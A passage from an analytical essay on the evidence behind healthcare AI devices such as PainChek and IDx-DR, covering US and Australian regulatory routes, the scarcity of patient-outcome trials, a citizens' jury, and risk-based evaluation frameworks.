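However, the app found pain much less often than the older scales did. At rest, 86% of PainChek assessments came out as "no pain", while the Abbey scale found at least mild pain in 43% of patients and another scale, PAINAD, found pain in 40%. Two tools can correlate well and still disagree about who is in pain if their cut-offs differ, and that disagreement matters more than the correlation when a patient's pain relief depends on the category. The study had no independent measure of pain, so it can't show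 which tool was right.

Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, studied 103 residents of US nursing homes. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey scale, and neither knew the other's score. Agreement ranged from 69% for mild pain to 93% for no pain. PainChek gave more stable results than the Abbey scale on retesting. The study addresses the earlier complaints about small samples and blinding, but two of the five authors work for PainChek, and it still uses the Abbey scale as the comparison.

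In October 2025 PainChek also gained approval in the United States. The order from the FDA (2025), the US regulator, covers nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia and requires staff to interpret the score alongside other clinical information. It also requires evidence that the product is accurate and gives consistent results on retesting. The label must describe the people whose data the developers used to build the algorithm, information that Rogers and her co-authors had been unable to find. Gray reports in *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience* that the FDA based its decision on an observational validation study.

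PainChek says the decision validates the app as "an evidence-based innovation" and expects it to help care providers improve outcomes and quality of life, but the FDA's conditions don't require evidence of either improvement.

Better pain scores don't necessarily lead to better pain relief. *Systematic pain assessment in nursing homes* (2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned nursing homes either to train staff in regular pain assessment, without AI, or to carry on as before. The training had no significant effect on residents' wellbeing or on their pain as judged by others. PainChek might do better because it takes about a minute, but staff still have to respond to the score with the right treatment.

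One randomised trial, at a private hospital in Western Australia with PainChek as a collaborator, could have provided outcome data. Its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry, *Optimising outcomes for frail hospitalised older adults* (ANZCTR, 2020), lists frailty as the main outcome and pain levels and pain treatment as secondary outcomes. The registry lists a protocol but no results.

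Even good results might not have shown whether the AI helps. Saunders, Crookes and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Pain Assessment*, surveyed patients from the wards that used the app. All of them could describe their own pain, so nurses entered the number each patient gave and did not use the facial analysis. Of the patients who answered the question, 84% agreed that the app could give a more accurate assessment, although in their case it had only recorded what they said.

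Another study, *Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress* (2023), evaluated a dementia program that included PainChek. The program also changed the residents' surroundings and activities, so it is impossible to isolate the app's effect.

The shortage of outcome data isn't due to a lack of patients. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* (2026) draws on 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents between 2018 and 2023. When the Australian government bought its 100,000 licences, it could have introduced the app at different homes on staggered dates and compared residents' pain treatment and distress before and after. That would have met the standard Rogers and her co-authors set, and no home would have had to wait long for the app.

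### Patients' own accounts

Neither product's studies included patient-reported outcome measures. Rogers and her co-authors want them partly because AI can change the relationship between patients and the people who care for them. Filming a resident's face might make a carer pay closer attention, but it might also lead the carer to trust the score over what the resident says or does. A study that records only scores would not detect either effect.

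In the ACCESS trial of IDx-DR, 96% of patients in the AI group were satisfied with the examination, and 85% said they would probably choose AI next time. This partly fills the gap, but satisfaction isn't a health outcome. In a fuller study, researchers would ask patients some years later whether they can still read or drive, and how much worry a false alarm caused.

Users' views are harder to get for PainChek, because the people it is meant for generally can't complete a questionnaire. The 2021 paper doesn't explain how to get them. Researchers could ask relatives, or test the app on people with milder dementia who can still describe their pain. So far they have mostly asked staff. In a small Scottish survey, reported in *Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek®* (2025), 75% of respondents said the app helped them assess and manage pain, while 32% saw problems that could affect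 care.

Rogers and her co-authors also objected on privacy grounds that PainChek stored facial images, which reveal who a person is and that they have dementia. Saunders and colleagues, who include PainChek's Jeff Hughes, say the app neither stores nor shares images, but some of the relatives they surveyed were still worried about what happened to the data.

In their 2022 letter, Rogers and colleagues argue that reports of new healthcare AI should include a systematic ethical evaluation. For the 2021 paper, they had to piece together information on consent, costs and conflicts of interest from scattered documents, and often found nothing. Including the evaluation in the study report would make those omissions visible to journal reviewers and buyers. The evaluation would not replace outcome data, and one written by a product's own developers would need the same scrutiny as the rest of their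 study.

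## What regulatory approval does and does not show

Regulatory approval lets a company sell a device for a stated purpose. It doesn't settle whether a particular clinic's patients would be better off if staff used the device, partly because regulators rarely require evidence that patients benefit, and partly because the benefit depends on what the clinic does now. An eye-screening system could be valuable in a town with no eye specialist but add almost nothing at a clinic next door to one.

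| Route to market | Which products | What the maker must show | Evidence of patient benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | That the two are substantially equivalent | Not required |
| US De Novo | Low or moderate risk, a new kind of device | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | Not required if the stated use is detection or measurement |
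| US premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | Depends on the stated use |
| Australian register, lowest class | Low risk | Very little | Not required |
| Australian register, higher classes | Higher risk | Safety and performance | Not a standard part of the review |
| Outside device law | Office, wellness and records software, some advice for clinicians | Nothing before sale | Not required |

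### The US routes

The FDA puts devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices are in Class II and reached the market through 510(k) clearance. To get this clearance, the maker shows that its product matches one already legally on sale closely enough in intended use, technology and test performance.

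*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that a maker can get FDA clearance for a product without testing it on new patients. Of the devices covered in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026), 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on similarity to an older device, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, and only 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a gap in the evidence can persist through several generations of products.

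The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on sale. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, where "effective" means that it does what the maker says it is for. IDx-DR took this route. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications* records that the FDA gave its maker intensive guidance on the study's statistics and endpoints, yet the study measured only accuracy. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can use that device as their comparison for 510(k) clearance.

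Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the strictest of the three and the only one that always requires clinical evidence. Only three of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list by July 2023 had gone through it.

### The Australian rules

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also sorts devices by risk, and a company must list its product on a national register before selling it. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, note that makers can generally certify their own low-risk products, while higher-risk products need a regulator's review. They expect an AI system for obtaining patients' consent to surgery would need evidence of safety and performance, training data relevant to Australians, and human oversight, but they do not list evidence that it improves patient outcomes.

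In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024), Rogers and her co-authors write that the TGA already covers some important matters, such as the evaluation of training data. They want health services to use their own quality, safety and governance processes to examine AI's effects on patient outcomes, clinicians and the wider system. On this view, a hospital should not rely on TGA approval alone.

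### Software that regulators don't review

US medical device law does not cover software for office administration, healthy living, patient records, or storing or displaying certain data. It also does not cover some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent guidance on wellness products and clinical advice as somewhat deregulatory.

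The exclusion for clinical advice relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias makes that a weak safeguard, especially if the clinician is busy and the software is usually right.

The gap is even bigger for general-purpose chatbots. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. The University of Sydney's *AI in primary care* (2025) describes an international review of AI in general practice led by Liliana Laranjo. The review found that most tools, including ChatGPT and the AI "scribes" that write up consultations, had gone into use without thorough evaluation or regulatory oversight. One in five British GPs reported using generative AI in 2024. There is no reliable figure for Australia, but one estimate is 40%.

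Most of the studies in the review were simulations. GPs who use scribes often say they don't want to go back to typing, but the scribes can leave out personal details that matter to a patient's care. A clinic could check for this fairly cheaply by comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations, if patients agree.

The TGA regulates language models that companies supply for a medical purpose. But a GP who puts a clinical question to a general chatbot may be using a product that nobody has submitted for that purpose.

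In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper describes an approach modeled on how doctors train and qualify, in which a device would first undergo benchmark tests and then a clinical check to confirm that it performs as intended. That would be much better than no review, but a device can perform as intended without making patients healthier.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

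Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) made the best recent count of outcome evidence, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They started with every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, and searched the medical literature for the devices' names alongside terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". Reviewers then read the trial registry entries by hand.

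Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) had a registered trial, and 12 had posted results. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another substitute measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but three of the trials.

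The trials also provided little of the evidence on different groups of patients that Rogers and her co-authors demand. Only nine of the 34 reported any results by subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials.

The true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary, and excluded trials that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome. But even if they missed nine in every ten devices with such evidence, about 98% of all the devices in their study would still have none.

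Randomised trials are similarly rare. Of the 691 devices on the FDA's list by July 2023, only six had public summaries that reported data from a randomised trial.

Some devices on the list don't need an outcome trial. Some entries are whole PET scanners with AI features, and other products only need evidence of accuracy for the job they do. The count also doesn't cover devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices are worse tested.

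However, evidence on performance is also patchy. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. A hospital can't cite accuracy as a reason to use a product that has no published accuracy data.

The FDA's list keeps growing. It had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

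### What approval tells patients

In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications*, Rogers, Draper and Carter write that regulatory approval indicates a level of independent assessment and can therefore build trust among clinicians and patients. But the scrutiny varies greatly. They contrast PainChek, whose regulatory class in Australia involved very little oversight of safety or efficacy, with IDx-DR, which needed a specific evidence base. Patients may not know that these classes exist, so Rogers and her co-authors want clear information about the evidence behind each type of approval.

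The FDA says the devices on its list have passed "a focused review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness". A patient could easily take this to mean people who use the device do better.

In the 2020 paper on breast cancer, Carter and colleagues ask for clear labels and also want governments, regulators and professional groups to ensure that AI enters health care through robust research settings. They warn that lawmakers can't add protections once the technology is in place.

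They don't say which body should enforce this. Whoever pays for care may be better placed to do so than the regulator. Until outcome data arrive, a health department could fund an approved product only for use within a study, and the company could still sell it elsewhere. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that payment policies in the United States currently cover cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, which weakens the incentive to collect it.

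### Experts on AI that keeps changing

Regulators traditionally assess a device once and expect it to stay much the same. Adaptive AI doesn't fit this approach because it continues to learn after it goes into use. For *Defining change* (2024), Aquino, Rogers and colleagues interviewed 72 people who develop, buy, deploy or regulate healthcare AI in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

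The interviewees said that there was no agreement on what counts as an adaptive change or which changes are significant, and that the rules were unclear. The researchers also saw signs of competing interests among the groups involved.

Aquino and colleagues conclude from this that device regulators can't manage adaptive AI alone. They call for coordination with accreditation agencies, professional organisations and health services, and for new arrangements that reflect the different roles in monitoring changes.

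In the United States, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it plans to make and how it will assess them. Changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new application. These plans work for changes that a maker can foresee, but they're less suited to a system that learns something different at each hospital.

### The citizens' jury

Rogers also co-wrote the 2024 report on a citizens' jury that considered when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households and chose 30 adults to reflect the population. The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, then met for three days in Sydney. Two fell ill, so 28 took part in the final discussions. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

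Six of their 15 recommendations deal mainly with evaluation:

- Someone must continually check that the benefits to patients and professionals outweigh the harms.
- Monitoring, auditing and reporting must be mandatory, and must cover bad outcomes, misuse and benefits.
- Applications to the regulator must state the system's purpose, efficacy, training data and flaws.
- To gain approval, a system must perform at least as well as current standard care.
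- Independent reviewers should assess the research, which should use representative Australian data unless there is good reason to use data from overseas.
- Studies of screening tools should reflect real clinical practice and follow standard trial procedures.

The jurors unanimously supported all six recommendations, which overlap heavily with what Rogers and her co-authors want. But the jurors justified the rule on matching standard care as a way to ensure accurate detection, and they did not explicitly demand proof of better patient outcomes before approval. Their other recommendations come closer to that demand by requiring checks on benefits and harms once a system is in use.

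The jury wasn't independent of Rogers, who was one of its four expert speakers and spoke on risks and harms. Another speaker covered benefits, and the speakers reviewed drafts of one another's talks. The jurors also recommended that access to AI in health care be a universal right of all Australians, so they were not hostile to it.

Discussing their results, Carter and colleagues say that evaluations often focus on overall accuracy and neglect bias and fairness. They suggest that a well-informed public might reject that approach as unjustifiable.

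### Would trials delay useful tools?

Requiring trial results before clinical use would delay medical AI, sometimes by years. MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, took about five years from first enrolment to main result. A health service that waited for that result would have gone without the cut in radiologists' workload in the meantime.

However, a trial gives some patients the new method straight away, and early adoption can go badly. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many US hospitals had already installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

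When hospitals buy an AI tool before there is evidence that it benefits patients, that evidence also becomes less likely ever to be gathered. Investors in AI health companies care more about regulatory clearance than about proof of benefit, so a company that already has hospital customers has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its product doesn't help.

Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest a compromise on timing. Makers would test a system on varied stored data before clearance and run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance. Afterwards, they would have to run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, measuring patient-centred outcomes. The order is sensible, but 2,000 people would be far too few for a breast screening trial like MASAI.

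Where patients now get no service, a useful trial can be quick, because researchers can soon see whether more people get diagnosed and treated.

### What if the software changes before the trial ends?

By the time researchers report a trial's results, the company may have replaced the version they tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this as one reason companies avoid trials.

A trial's results still have value after the software is updated, because a trial like MASAI tests a way of organising care as well as a particular program. A hospital could run the old and new versions on the same recent cases. If both flag essentially the same patients, the trial's results should still apply, but if the new version finds many more cancers, the hospital needs new outcome data.

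This is harder with general-purpose models, which can change in many ways at once. A clinic that uses one should at least know which version it has and be able to refuse an update until someone has tested it.

### Should the evidence depend on the risk?

Allen and colleagues think so, and they offer the most developed alternative to a uniform demand for outcome data. A hospital would first ask whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the system, then look for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, and then weigh harms against benefits. The result would place the system in one of three categories:

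| Category | Their examples | Before and during use |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Writing discharge summaries, analysing diagnostic images | Direct use with monitoring |
| Moderate risk | Emergency triage, allocating donor livers | Ethics approval, human oversight and a comparative prospective study, such as a randomised trial |
| High risk | Choosing embryos for IVF | Ethics approval, human oversight and early studies of safety and usefulness |

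The method scores a harm by multiplying its probability, its severity and the uncertainty about both. It defines uncertainty as 1 divided by confidence, so halving the confidence doubles the risk, which is a sensible penalty for weak evidence. But it scores benefits the same way. Taken literally, halving the confidence also doubles the expected benefit, which would reward a company for not testing its claims. A hospital that uses the method should discount uncertain benefits instead.

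On moderate-risk tools, Allen and colleagues agree closely with Rogers and her co-authors. Both groups want research oversight, a comparison with existing care and attention to who bears the harms. Allen and colleagues also match their categories to the stages of IDEAL, the stepwise testing model recommended in the 2020 paper.

Carter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that health care should arguably prohibit AI whose decisions nobody can explain. Allen and colleagues would instead judge such a system by its risks and benefits, which seems more reasonable if good outcome data exist. If a system demonstrably saved lives, doctors would have little reason to withhold it just because they couldn't explain each of its decisions.

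The more serious disagreement is about diagnostic images. Allen and colleagues treat image analysis as minimal risk, so a hospital could start using it with monitoring but no comparative study. They list misdiagnosis and over-reliance on the software as harms, but not overdiagnosis, which routine monitoring would be unlikely to detect. Their scheme would handle this better if the risk category depended on whether a product changes who gets diagnosed.
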